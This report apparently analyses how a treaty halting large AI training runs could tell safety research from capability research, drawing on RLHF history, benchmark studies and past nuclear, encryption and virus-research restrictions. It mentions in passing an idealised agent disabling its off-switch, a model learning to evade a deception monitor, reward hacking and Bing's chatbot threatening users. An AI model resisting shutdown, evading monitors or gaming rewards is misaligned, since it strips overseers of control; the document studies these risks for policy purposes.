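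Work like Transluce's seems a good candidate for protection under a halt, because it checks the quality of existing tests and its findings do little to help anyone train a stronger model. The overlap with capability research is larger when evaluators build new tests of hard technical skills and publish the questions along with a program that grades the answers.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the strongest example of alignment research that changed the AI industry. Researchers first developed it because people can often recognise the behaviour they want from an AI system without being able to write it down as a rule.

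A developer first has the model produce pairs of answers and asks people which answer in each pair is better. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score, r, so that differences between scores predict people's choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and a lead of two points raises that chance to about 88%. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers with high scores, usually subtracting a penalty when it strays too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model tends to find odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

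Researchers at OpenAI began work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017. They hoped to move on to having AI assistants help people judge work too complex for them to judge alone. An early attempt with language models used a design older than the Transformer and looked unpromising. By 2019 a larger team had the method working on better models, and others then turned it into a product. OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model knew less, so these preferences don't measure raw ability, but for customers RLHF had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

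ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January.

### Did RLHF do more harm than good?

Alignment researchers then disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF and how much that success sped up AI development.

Defenders of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) argue that a field has to solve simple problems before it can make progress on hard ones. They say researchers had to build a system that used human feedback before anyone could study how it fails, and that several more ambitious alignment proposals need the same components. They also doubt that RLHF was essential to commercial success. They think developers could have achieved nearly the same effect by training a model on examples of good conversations, and that people were really responding to a free and convenient way to talk to a model whose abilities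 they had underestimated. One researcher who led the work at OpenAI guessed that their contribution had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Critics reply that RLHF was important to ChatGPT's success because earlier chatbots had failed largely by saying offensive or bizarre things. RLHF is particularly good at preventing this, since it can lower the chance of bad answers as well as raise the chance of good ones. One critic estimated that ChatGPT led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF, and said ChatGPT started a race between Google and Microsoft.

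The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. Once the critic explained that the $10 billion was part of some $200–500 billion in total spending on AI, the defender accepted this as plausible and estimated that the money might bring advanced AI forward by a week or two. The defender put the effect of ChatGPT's release as a whole at one to four weeks, while the critic put it at eight to sixteen because the new money seemed more likely than most to go into the pursuit of AGI. These are guesses, and neither side could measure the effect.

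Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in early 2023, is weak evidence either way because outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained it. Some believed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, which would support the critics. Others thought that Microsoft had just used poor examples, and pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

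The critics seem right that RLHF made chat products much easier to sell, and the defenders seem right that some company would have done the same before long. Defenders also point to an overhang, arguing that if models had remained awkward to use, people would have underestimated them for longer and then had a bigger shock.

Most of the alleged harm from RLHF came through money and competition, which led to larger training runs. A treaty banning those runs would stop developers from using the profits of a similarly useful breakthrough to train a stronger frontier model, though they could still spend them on lobbying to end the halt. The breakthrough would also still make models more useful, and if it made a small model as attractive as a much larger one, it would be the kind of algorithmic progress the treaty's drafters fear.

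### From human feedback to reasoning models

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers looked for substitutes. In 2022 Anthropic published a method in which a model compares answers against a written list of principles, and its choices replace many of the human ones. This is attractive as alignment research because anyone can read the principles and argue about them. It also removed a limit on how much feedback developers could afford. A model that can judge whether an answer is harmful can often judge whether it is clear or correct, so the same method can also train for those qualities.

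Reward models are similarly useful for both safety and capability research. Better ones are harder to exploit, which should reduce reward hacking. They also let developers train for longer before the scores stop reflecting output quality, and so gain more capability from each run.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often does without a reward model. Instead, a computer checks each answer, and training strengthens the steps that led to correct ones. DeepSeek used this method for what was clearly capability research, reporting in January 2025 that it had raised the score of an experimental version of R1 on a difficult American school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%, without any human-written solutions to imitate.

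Alignment work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably brought reasoning models forward somewhat without being necessary for them. Teams working on RLHF had learned to run reinforcement learning on large language models and had built the software for it, and reasoning researchers could adapt both. But reinforcement learning is much older than RLHF, and rewarding correct answers is a simple idea.

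Alignment researchers now have to study this kind of training, whatever its origin, because a model may learn to exploit loopholes during it. The training has also helped them, because reasoning models write out their steps and a supervisor can read them. That benefit seems to be shrinking. Lindsey cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. A study of how to keep reasoning readable would have a safety purpose, but it might be worth doing only with the best available reasoning methods.

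Research on training methods overlaps with capability research far more than interpretability or testing does. Someone else usually has to turn an interpretability result into a better network, and a test improves a model only if someone trains on it. But a better way of getting a model to do what people want directly improves the product. Some researchers think alignment and capability can't be separated at all.

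### Research with little overlap

Some safety research needs no modern AI model. Mathematicians who study agent theory ask how an idealised decision-maker would behave under given assumptions. Suppose an agent expects a value of 10 from finishing its task and 0 if someone switches it off. If it always picks the option with the highest expected value, it will disable the switch whenever doing so reduces the value it expects from the task by less than 10. If its designers promised it a compensating 10 for being switched off, it would have no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working or report that it is broken.

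Results like this one clarify what a safe system would have to do and can show that a simple remedy fails. They don't explain how to train a language model, and there is no well-known case in which they have improved one. Much work on detecting harmful behaviour in existing models also carries little risk, because it alerts developers to problems without showing them how to build a stronger model.

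Theoretical safety research may have had little effect on capability only because it has had little success. MIRI, which did much of this work in the 2010s, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it worried that insight into how minds work could speed up AI development. One alignment researcher has suggested that understanding language models well enough to align them might mean being able to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Someone with that much understanding could probably find far more efficient designs than today's, which came largely from guesswork.

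That would be the new paradigm Scher and colleagues worry about. Officials could read the book draft's rule on approaches other than machine learning broadly enough to also cover the theory of agents. The November draft's narrower rule seems better suited to this theory, which has produced no usable design in decades, provided that theorists would recognise a dangerous result and report it before publishing.

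## Tests for deciding whether a project is permitted

Under the MIRI drafts, the Research Controls division would have to rule on individual projects, including many that help both safety and capability. Article VIII doesn't explain how the division should decide. It could borrow some tests from AI researchers, although the researchers designed them for choosing good research topics, not for enforcing a ban.

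### Measuring safety against capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that safety research should improve the balance between safety and general capability, meaning accuracy, reasoning and planning on typical tasks. A smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can also do more deliberate harm, so a method that raises a safety score by making the model better at everything may not reduce the overall risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a side effect on general capability a "capabilities externality".

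Their test has two steps. Researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score, then how much it improves measures of general capability. One way to write the comparison is:

extra safety = rise in safety score − s × rise in capability score

Here s is how much the safety score normally rises with each point of capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of detecting unusual inputs, which more accurate image models tend to do better. If s is 0.5, a method that adds 4 points of detection and 6 points of accuracy provides only 1 point of extra safety, while one that adds 3 points of detection and no accuracy provides 3.

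This balance doesn't quite suit a halt, because a method with a huge safety benefit and a large capability gain would pass and still weaken the limit on training. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest a stricter version that would suit a halt better, in which the capability gain is close to zero.

One objection to separating safety research from capability research is that some safety problems can't be studied without more capable systems. One reply is that safety researchers can leave building those systems to the rest of the field and use the results later, but during a halt the rest of the field would have stopped.

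### Checking what a safety score measures

The first step assumes that a safety score measures safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this for many common benchmarks, or standard tests. They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting all the benchmarks on the same scale, they combined them into one number for each model:

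capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark. The weights, w, come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most across models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no consistent relationship. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model. They counted correlations below 0.4 as low. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was about 0.68.

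| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Methods for supervising very capable models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 0.20 |
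| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability, and a benchmark's stated purpose didn't reliably indicate whether it did. Researchers describe both jailbreaks and ANLI, a set of questions written to fool older models, as tests of robustness to attack, but ANLI scores had a 0.82 correlation with capability.

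Small choices in scoring also mattered. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. It is the sum of the calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Using only the calibration error removed most of the correlation.

For most of these fields, Ren and colleagues also wrote out plausible arguments that the field was or wasn't distinct from capability research, and they found such arguments unreliable. A committee that has to decide from written proposals could therefore be misled by similar arguments.

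However, these correlations describe benchmarks and can't show on their own whether a project would make models more capable. A high correlation means the division shouldn't accept a better score as proof of a safety benefit, but a researcher might use a benchmark like TruthfulQA only to study a finished model. A low correlation doesn't show that a project should be permitted, because a new training method could improve both jailbreak resistance and capability.

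Later studies support the general warning but suggest that individual correlations are unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its headline score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model correctly cleared harmless records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 for the first nine models they tested. An applicant who could choose both the scoring rule and the models could make the same benchmark look independent of capability or closely tied to it.

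*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others in their own category. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship was negative, so more capable models did worse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular capability ranking.

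There may not be a single "safety score" to put in the formula. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues had found to be distinct from capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many were barely correlated with one another. The division would need to know which kind of safety a project was meant to improve and test for that.

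### Comparing effects on risk

Differential technology development is the principle of delaying technologies that increase risk while speeding up those that reduce it. In *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, which announces their paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), gives the example of low-emission technologies, which governments have promoted because they replace more harmful ones, and suggests treating synthetic biology and AI similarly.

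For a research project, the principle means asking whether the world would be safer if the result arrived sooner, regardless of whether the work is called safety research. An alignment method could fail this test if its main effect was to make stronger models easier to sell, and a cheaper way of running an existing monitor could pass.

Whether to permit a project depends on who else is likely to make the same discovery. At present, a safety researcher can argue that a competitor would find a new training trick within months anyway, so publishing it does little harm. That argument would be much weaker during a halt, because most competitors would have stopped looking. Publishing a result that was fairly harmless in 2026 could shorten the protection a treaty provides by years.

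To apply the principle, governments must be able to predict a technology's effects and change the timing of its arrival. *Differential technology development* concludes that both are "sometimes viable". That is enough for setting funding priorities, but a licensing body would need an answer for every application.

### Judging a project before it starts

All of these tests work better after a project than before it. Hendrycks and Mazeika's test compares a model with and without the new method, so someone has to develop the method first. Ren and colleagues' test requires scores from many models, and a new benchmark has none. The effect on risk depends on what researchers find and who uses it. A small pilot in a closed facility could provide some evidence before the full project, although a method whose advantage grows with scale might look harmless in a pilot.

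Researchers could also relabel capability work as safety research. Ren and colleagues describe three ways this already happens: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety research, companies present capability gains as safety progress to look responsible, and academics describe projects in terms that appeal to safety funders. For example, "scalable oversight" originally meant supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully judge, but Ren and colleagues say researchers increasingly use the term for methods that improve performance in mathematics.

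A halt would add a stronger motive, because the label could decide whether a project was legal. Researchers now advertise capability gains, but under a halt they would have reason to hide them, perhaps by tuning a method badly or testing it on questions the model already answers well. The division should therefore choose the benchmarks itself and have a separate team run them. Voluntary standards probably wouldn't be enough. Ren and colleagues report that early work on robustness to corrupted images used measures that corrected for capability, but later researchers gradually moved away from them.

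### Six example projects

The table applies the November version of Article VIII to six hypothetical projects. No official has ruled on cases like these, so the outcomes are only one interpretation of the text. "Free" means Article VIII would not restrict the project.

| Project | Outcome | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping features in an existing open model | Free | It doesn't change how anyone trains a model |
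| Dangerous-capability test with a new fine-tuning procedure | Controlled | The procedure brings out much more ability in general-purpose models |
| New reward model | Undecided | Nobody yet knows how much it would raise general capability |
| Optimiser that cuts training computation threefold | Banned | It would make any training run cheaper |
| Monitor that reads internal activity | Free | Nobody uses its output to train the model |
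| Theorem about agents | Free | It doesn't provide a usable algorithm |

The feature map is the easiest case under Article VIII, but the numerical tests do little to help decide it. The project doesn't change the model, so there is no capability gain to measure, and Ren and colleagues left out this kind of research because it had no well-established benchmarks. A comparison of risks would favour the project unless the map revealed a mechanism worth copying, as induction heads were for H3.

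In the second project, a team wants to know whether an open model could help someone make a biological weapon. The test would be free if it used only prompts, tools and known fine-tuning methods. But heavy elicitation might involve inventing a better fine-tuning procedure, and a procedure that greatly improved results on many tasks would fit the definition of restricted research. Controlled status seems more sensible than a ban because the Coalition Technical Body would need such tests, and Scher and colleagues want the body to track new elicitation methods.

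The numerical tests contradict each other here. The project would fail Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, because measured capability rises and the model becomes no safer. But Ren and colleagues found that benchmarks of weapons knowledge were clearly distinct from capability progress, since a model gets a higher safety score for knowing less. Neither test measures the project's value, which depends on what officials do with the project's findings.

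The reward model is harder to classify. If it predicts people's preferences more accurately and is more difficult to exploit, it would improve a method for training general-purpose systems, so its status depends on whether the resulting capability gain is "significant". The gain could be significant, since Hendrycks and Mazeika use learning from preferences as an example of safety work with predictable capability gains, because users prefer smarter models. The high correlation for MT-Bench is consistent with this. The team could improve its chances of approval by designing a reward model that scores only honesty, then running a pilot to check whether scores in mathematics and programming stay flat.

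Reviewers could ask of any borderline project whether the team can get the same safety result in a way that gives less help to others. For example, a team might want to plant a flaw in a large model and study it, but the run would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the treaty's ceiling. A new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, would bring the run down to the ceiling. By the standard estimate, a threefold saving is a year of algorithmic progress, and other people could use it whatever the team's intentions. It would be safer for the team to ask for an exemption and use three times as much computation with an existing optimiser. The extra computation would go into one supervised run, while a new optimiser would reduce the computation needed for every later run, including illegal ones.

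A deception monitor is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and warns an operator when it finds signs of deception. It is similar to detecting unusual inputs, an area where Hendrycks and Mazeika found that researchers could make progress without making models much more capable. The monitor's status would change if developers rewarded the model for avoiding its warnings, because it would then be part of a training method. The model might also learn to evade it.

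The theorem shows that an idealised agent with certain goals would not resist being switched off. There is no model to score, so only the comparison of risks applies. The theorem falls outside the November draft's narrow rule on other approaches to AI, because it proves that such an agent could exist without explaining how to build one. If the proof included an efficient method of planning, the division should review the proof before publication.

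### The cost of each kind of error

The division could make two kinds of error. It could ban useful safety work, which would delay the end of the halt and make it more likely that the halt collapses first. Or it could permit a dangerous advance, which would weaken the limits on training and shorten the time for which they protect anyone. Since both errors cost time, a simple rule can compare them. The division should permit a project if:

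v > p × d

Here v is how much sooner the project would help researchers solve alignment, p is the chance that it produces a dangerous advance, and d is the protection lost if it does. Suppose a project would save one month of alignment research, and the danger is another invention like the Transformer, worth about two years of algorithmic progress. The division should permit the project only if p is below 1/24, or about 4%.

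People's views on how difficult alignment is affect the result mainly by changing v, the value they place on the project. Someone who thinks a few more good experiments would solve alignment might value the project at three months and accept a risk of up to 12.5%. Someone who expects current methods to fail on superintelligence might value it at a week and accept only about 1%. Scher and colleagues are closer to the second view, because they think alignment is probably difficult and want to prepare for a long halt. If alignment is impossible, v is zero for almost everything except research that could prove it impossible.

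Even a pessimist about alignment has reason to permit some doubtful projects. If the problem is very hard, the solution may come from an unusual idea, and a committee that rejects most unusual ideas might reject that one. A pessimist could reasonably be strict about small improvements to today's training methods and generous towards theory and interpretability, where p is usually lower and an occasional result might be worth years.

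Controlled status could provide an option between leaving a project unrestricted and banning it. If a closed facility had a 90% chance of keeping a dangerous result from spreading, the expected loss in the first example would fall from 24 months to 2.4, and the division could accept a p of about 42%. Nobody has shown that a facility could keep such a secret for decades, but even much weaker containment would allow more alignment research than having only those two options.

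Officials would probably worry more about permitting a dangerous project than about rejecting a useful one, because people might eventually trace a dangerous advance back to them, but nobody would learn what a rejected project could have found. Companies could also lobby for their projects, while a small alignment lab would have little influence, so officials might be too lenient with companies and too strict with small labs. They could partly correct for this by having outside researchers re-examine a random sample of rejected proposals each year.

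## What earlier research bans and US law suggest

Governments have restricted research before. The United States made nuclear weapons research secret by law, treated encryption as a weapon under its export rules, and stopped funding certain experiments on viruses. In each case, officials had to decide what to restrict and who could grant exceptions, as they would under a halt on AI training. American law also matters because the United States would help lead the proposed coalition and would have to enforce the rules on its own researchers and companies.

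### Nuclear secrecy

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the United States could restrict AI research, describes how scientists feared that Nazi Germany would use their results to build a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard led an effort to withhold papers from publication, and in February 1940 he was perhaps the first to hold one back.

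The most important of these papers reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that a chain reaction can continue. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. A few physicists may have held back the German programme for the rest of the war by keeping one measurement secret. They were also lucky, since the secrecy would have made little difference if the Germans had measured correctly. Far more people can run a small AI experiment today than could make those measurements then, and they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

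The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this voluntary silence a legal requirement. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers information about making and using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created, without any decision by an official. The rule applies to private and academic researchers as well as government employees.

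A born-secret rule for AI would restrict a discovery as soon as it was made, without waiting for an official's decision. But it works only if researchers can recognise a secret when they produce one. Nuclear scientists usually could, because many of the sensitive facts were specific, such as the critical mass of plutonium or the design of a bomb. An AI researcher who finds a better way to select training data may not know for months whether it matters.

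Congress loosened the system in 1954 so that companies could develop nuclear power. Scientists could then share restricted research with industry. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, could also declassify information if its release posed no "undue risk" to national defence, whereas the older test was only whether release would harm defence. So the main exception came from demand for a civilian product. Almost all AI research already has civilian uses, so a halt would face similar pressure from the start.

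The only court ruling on the born-secret rule came in 1979. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how to make a hydrogen bomb, and the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it. The judge agreed, reasoning that freedom of speech could not protect information destructive enough to end both free speech and life. Another newspaper then published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court considered the question, so the rule is still law but almost untested.

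The effect of secrecy is hard to judge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but no terrorist group or other private organisation is widely known to have obtained one. The difficulty of producing enriched uranium or plutonium probably explains more of that record than secrecy does. Prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data have been very rare, partly because a trial could reveal more of what the government wants to protect. Prosecutors in an AI case would face the same problem, because they would have to explain in court why a method was dangerous.

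### Encryption as a weapon

In 1954 the US government put cryptography on its list of munitions, which made it a crime to export it without a licence from the State Department. The list came to include any software that could keep information secret, so whether a product was restricted depended on what it did rather than how much harm it could cause. The rule also affected teaching, because telling a foreigner about an encryption method could count as an export. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, could not discuss the technical details of encryption in a course on computer law if foreign students attended.

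Mark and Scher note that as early as 1917, Congress also let the commissioner of patents declare certain privately developed patents secret. This power applies only to inventors who apply for a patent, so it doesn't cover someone who publishes an idea or uses it without applying.

The export rules were poor at stopping ideas from spreading. The government had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The RSA algorithm made it practical soon afterwards. By the early 1990s activists were printing encryption algorithms in books and on T-shirts, and the programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program on the internet.

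Businesses wanted encryption as well. Banks needed it for transfers and online shops needed it for payments. American software companies had to sell weaker versions of their products abroad. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would have strongly encrypted communications but let police with a court order decrypt them. Companies, scientists and civil liberties groups objected, and the government abandoned it in 1996.

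Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, brought the main lawsuit. He had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it together with the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The State Department considered the code a munition that needed a licence. In 1996 a federal district court in California sided with Bernstein and treated the code as speech.

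The government loosened the controls quickly from then on. It moved most commercial encryption from the State Department to the Department of Commerce in 1996, and in 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits on retail and open-source products. The courts were probably only part of the reason. The 2000 change came shortly before an appeals court ruled in Junger's favour, and American companies were by then losing sales because of the limits.

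A more efficient training method is much like an encryption algorithm. A researcher can describe it in a few pages, anyone with suitable computers can use it, and companies would pay well for it. The export rules on encryption did not bind foreign competitors, a weakness that a treaty would avoid. But a treaty would not remove the commercial pressure, which would be much greater for AI than it was for encryption.

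### Voluntary pauses in biology

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then a new technique. At the Asilomar conference in California the following year, scientists agreed on precautions that depended on how hazardous each type of experiment was likely to be. They mostly attached conditions to the work instead of banning it. The Soviet Union, which had a secret biological weapons programme, continued such experiments during the pause.

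Researchers often mention Asilomar as a model for AI. Its precautions were mainly meant to keep organisms inside a laboratory, where they could not harm anyone outside. But a researcher can memorize an algorithm and take it out of the laboratory. The closest equivalent in the MIRI drafts, controlled research under monitoring, would therefore have to contain knowledge as well as objects.

Flu researchers began a second voluntary pause in January 2012, after two teams had created mutant forms of the bird flu virus H5N1. They planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for about a year.

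### The 2014 pause on virus research

Two years later the government imposed its own pause, which covered gain-of-function research. These experiments give an organism a new or stronger ability, in this case a virus's ability to spread or cause disease. The pause is the closest parallel to a halt on AI research, because an experiment meant to help scientists prepare for a pandemic could also start one.

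The U.S. government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October 2014, following accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories. Agencies would release no new funding for projects that they could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. Tests on naturally occurring viruses could continue unless the tests were likely to have the same effect. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government only asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily.

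The pause immediately affected defensive research. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that scientists had no mice or other rodents in which to test drugs against MERS, which was then spreading in the Middle East. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, wanted to adapt the virus to make mice sick, as her group had already done with SARS. Because mice are mammals, the project fell within the pause's definition. Another researcher was ordered to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses, although the written definition seems to have allowed such surveillance.

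Researchers argued at a public meeting in December 2014 that their changes would make the MERS virus worse for mice but probably not for people. This persuaded Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments. KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that several of the scientists learned the day after the meeting that they could resume their work. In all, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, exempted five MERS studies and two flu studies that month, according to CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014).

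Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports the final numbers from Francis Collins, then the director of NIH. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received funding through case-by-case exemptions. If those ten include the seven from December 2014, officials granted only three more exemptions in the next three years. The other 11 projects waited until the pause ended on 19 December 2017. The government took more than three years to finish, although it had planned to take less than one.

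The mouse studies were allowed because a reviewer could separate the useful effect from the dangerous one. That was much harder for the bird flu experiments of Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, because they had to produce the dangerous property to study it. He wanted to learn which mutations would let the virus spread between people. Fouchier did not apply for an exemption, but asked the government to define the experiments of concern more clearly so that the rest of the work could continue.

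In AI research, a monitor that reads a model's internal activity is like the mouse studies, since reviewers can see that it does not improve the model. A new method of training on human feedback is closer to the flu experiments, because the same improvement can be both useful and dangerous. The 2014 exemptions suggest that a review body could clear many projects like the monitor within weeks, but they give much less reason for optimism about projects like the new training method.

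Even a project that NIH allowed could start a long argument. In one NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, researchers put the spike proteins of eight other coronaviruses into a bat virus called WIV1, and the modified virus could infect human cells. NIH decided that the pause did not cover the study, but critics disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), defenders replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. A rule against "significant" gains in AI capability would lead to similar disputes about the baseline, for example if a new training procedure brought a weak model up to a level that other models had already reached.

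### What replaced the pause

The government has rewritten its rules on this research four times since 2014.

| Rule | What it covers | Who can allow the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Making three kinds of virus more harmful or contagious in mammals | Head of the funding agency | 21 projects stopped, 10 exempted |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced viruses that could cause a pandemic | Funding agency, after review by health officials | Very few reviews |
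| 2024 policy | Listed agents, and any pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Research institution and funding agency, with further review for the second group | Replaced |
| 2025 order | Work with any of seven dangerous outcomes | Agency head, with White House review | More than 40 awards suspended |
| 2026 policy | Nearly the same seven outcomes | Nobody, for work that meets the definition | Agencies have until January 2027 to issue guidance |

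Under the 2017 framework, scientists had to convince a panel that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. A similar test for an AI safety team would be whether it could get its result in a way that gives less help to others. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, pointed out that scientists can always get around this requirement by asking a question that only a dangerous experiment can answer, such as whether a particular virus could evolve to spread between people. An AI team could do the same by asking how a new training method behaves in a very large model.

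Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The Department of Health and Human Services was the only agency to set up such a review. The panel probably saw so few projects because officials first decided which ones to send to it. The MIRI drafts would leave a similar screening step to national governments.

The 2024 policy covered many more organisms and was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May 2025 Donald Trump signed a White House order to replace it, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ended funding for such work in China and other countries with weak oversight. It defined the research by its outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more resistant to treatment, and covered only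 work that could have significant consequences for society. Violators could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

That added condition left a lot to the judgement of whoever applied it. NIH asked staff at its infectious disease institute to list projects that might fit the definition. The staff cut the list to the projects they judged dangerous, but NIH's deputy director overruled them and had the full list paused, according to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. A letter led by the American Society for Microbiology objected that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments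 and tests.

These suspensions went well beyond the 2014 pause, and they support the worry that officials under pressure will stop too much research. Staff who tried to separate dangerous work from ordinary work got into trouble for it. An official reviewing alignment research during a halt might conclude that stopping all of it is personally safer than trying to decide which projects are dangerous.

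The order gave the White House 120 days to write a new policy, but it took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the listed outcomes. A second category, "potential" dangerous research, may go ahead if an independent review body concludes that it does not meet the definition. The body should normally decide within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the reviews.

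The middle category requires researchers to show that a project is not dangerous, changing the experiment if necessary. Unlike controlled research in the MIRI drafts, it does not let them do dangerous work under supervision. A halt with the same rule would exclude alignment experiments that had a real risk of improving capabilities, even if their benefit was large.

Two other features of the policy would be useful in a halt. Project leaders must declare in writing whether their research falls under the policy, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that research falls outside it. The policy also defines "potential" as an outcome that experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes possible but very unlikely results. But the audits can catch only dangerous work that somebody has labelled safe, and the policy has no similar audit for useful work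 that reviewers have wrongly rejected.

The policy does not cover much private research. It strongly encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures but cannot compel them to. About a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector, according to a 2023 estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service. The 2025 order had called for a plan within 180 days to cover such research. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation.

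### Why a ban on publication would be difficult

The government could avoid some of these gaps by classifying AI research, as it does nuclear research. But Mark and Scher think that enforcing this would probably involve a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. The amendment covers academic research and probably commercial research, though courts may protect commercial research less. The drafts' clause against publishing and teaching banned research would therefore be one of the hardest parts of a halt to enforce in the United States. A treaty would not solve this, because it cannot override the First Amendment.

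Classifying a document is not enough to stop its publication. *The New York Times* obtained the Pentagon Papers, a set of classified Defense Department documents, in 1971. The government still had to ask the courts to block publication, and the Supreme Court refused. To succeed, the government would have had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

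Suppose a researcher wants to publish an optimiser that cuts training computation threefold. Any damage might well be irreparable, because nobody can withdraw a published method. It would be much harder to show that the damage was direct or immediate, because somebody would first have to read the paper, get enough chips, break the limits on training and build a system that escaped human control, perhaps years later. Experts also disagree about how likely that last step is.

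*The Progressive* case gives the government some support, because the judge blocked publication even though a reader of the article would also have needed scarce materials and a lot of time to build a bomb. However, the government in that case could point to the known effects of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. They want any law on AI research to include provisions that would justify such a restraint in court.

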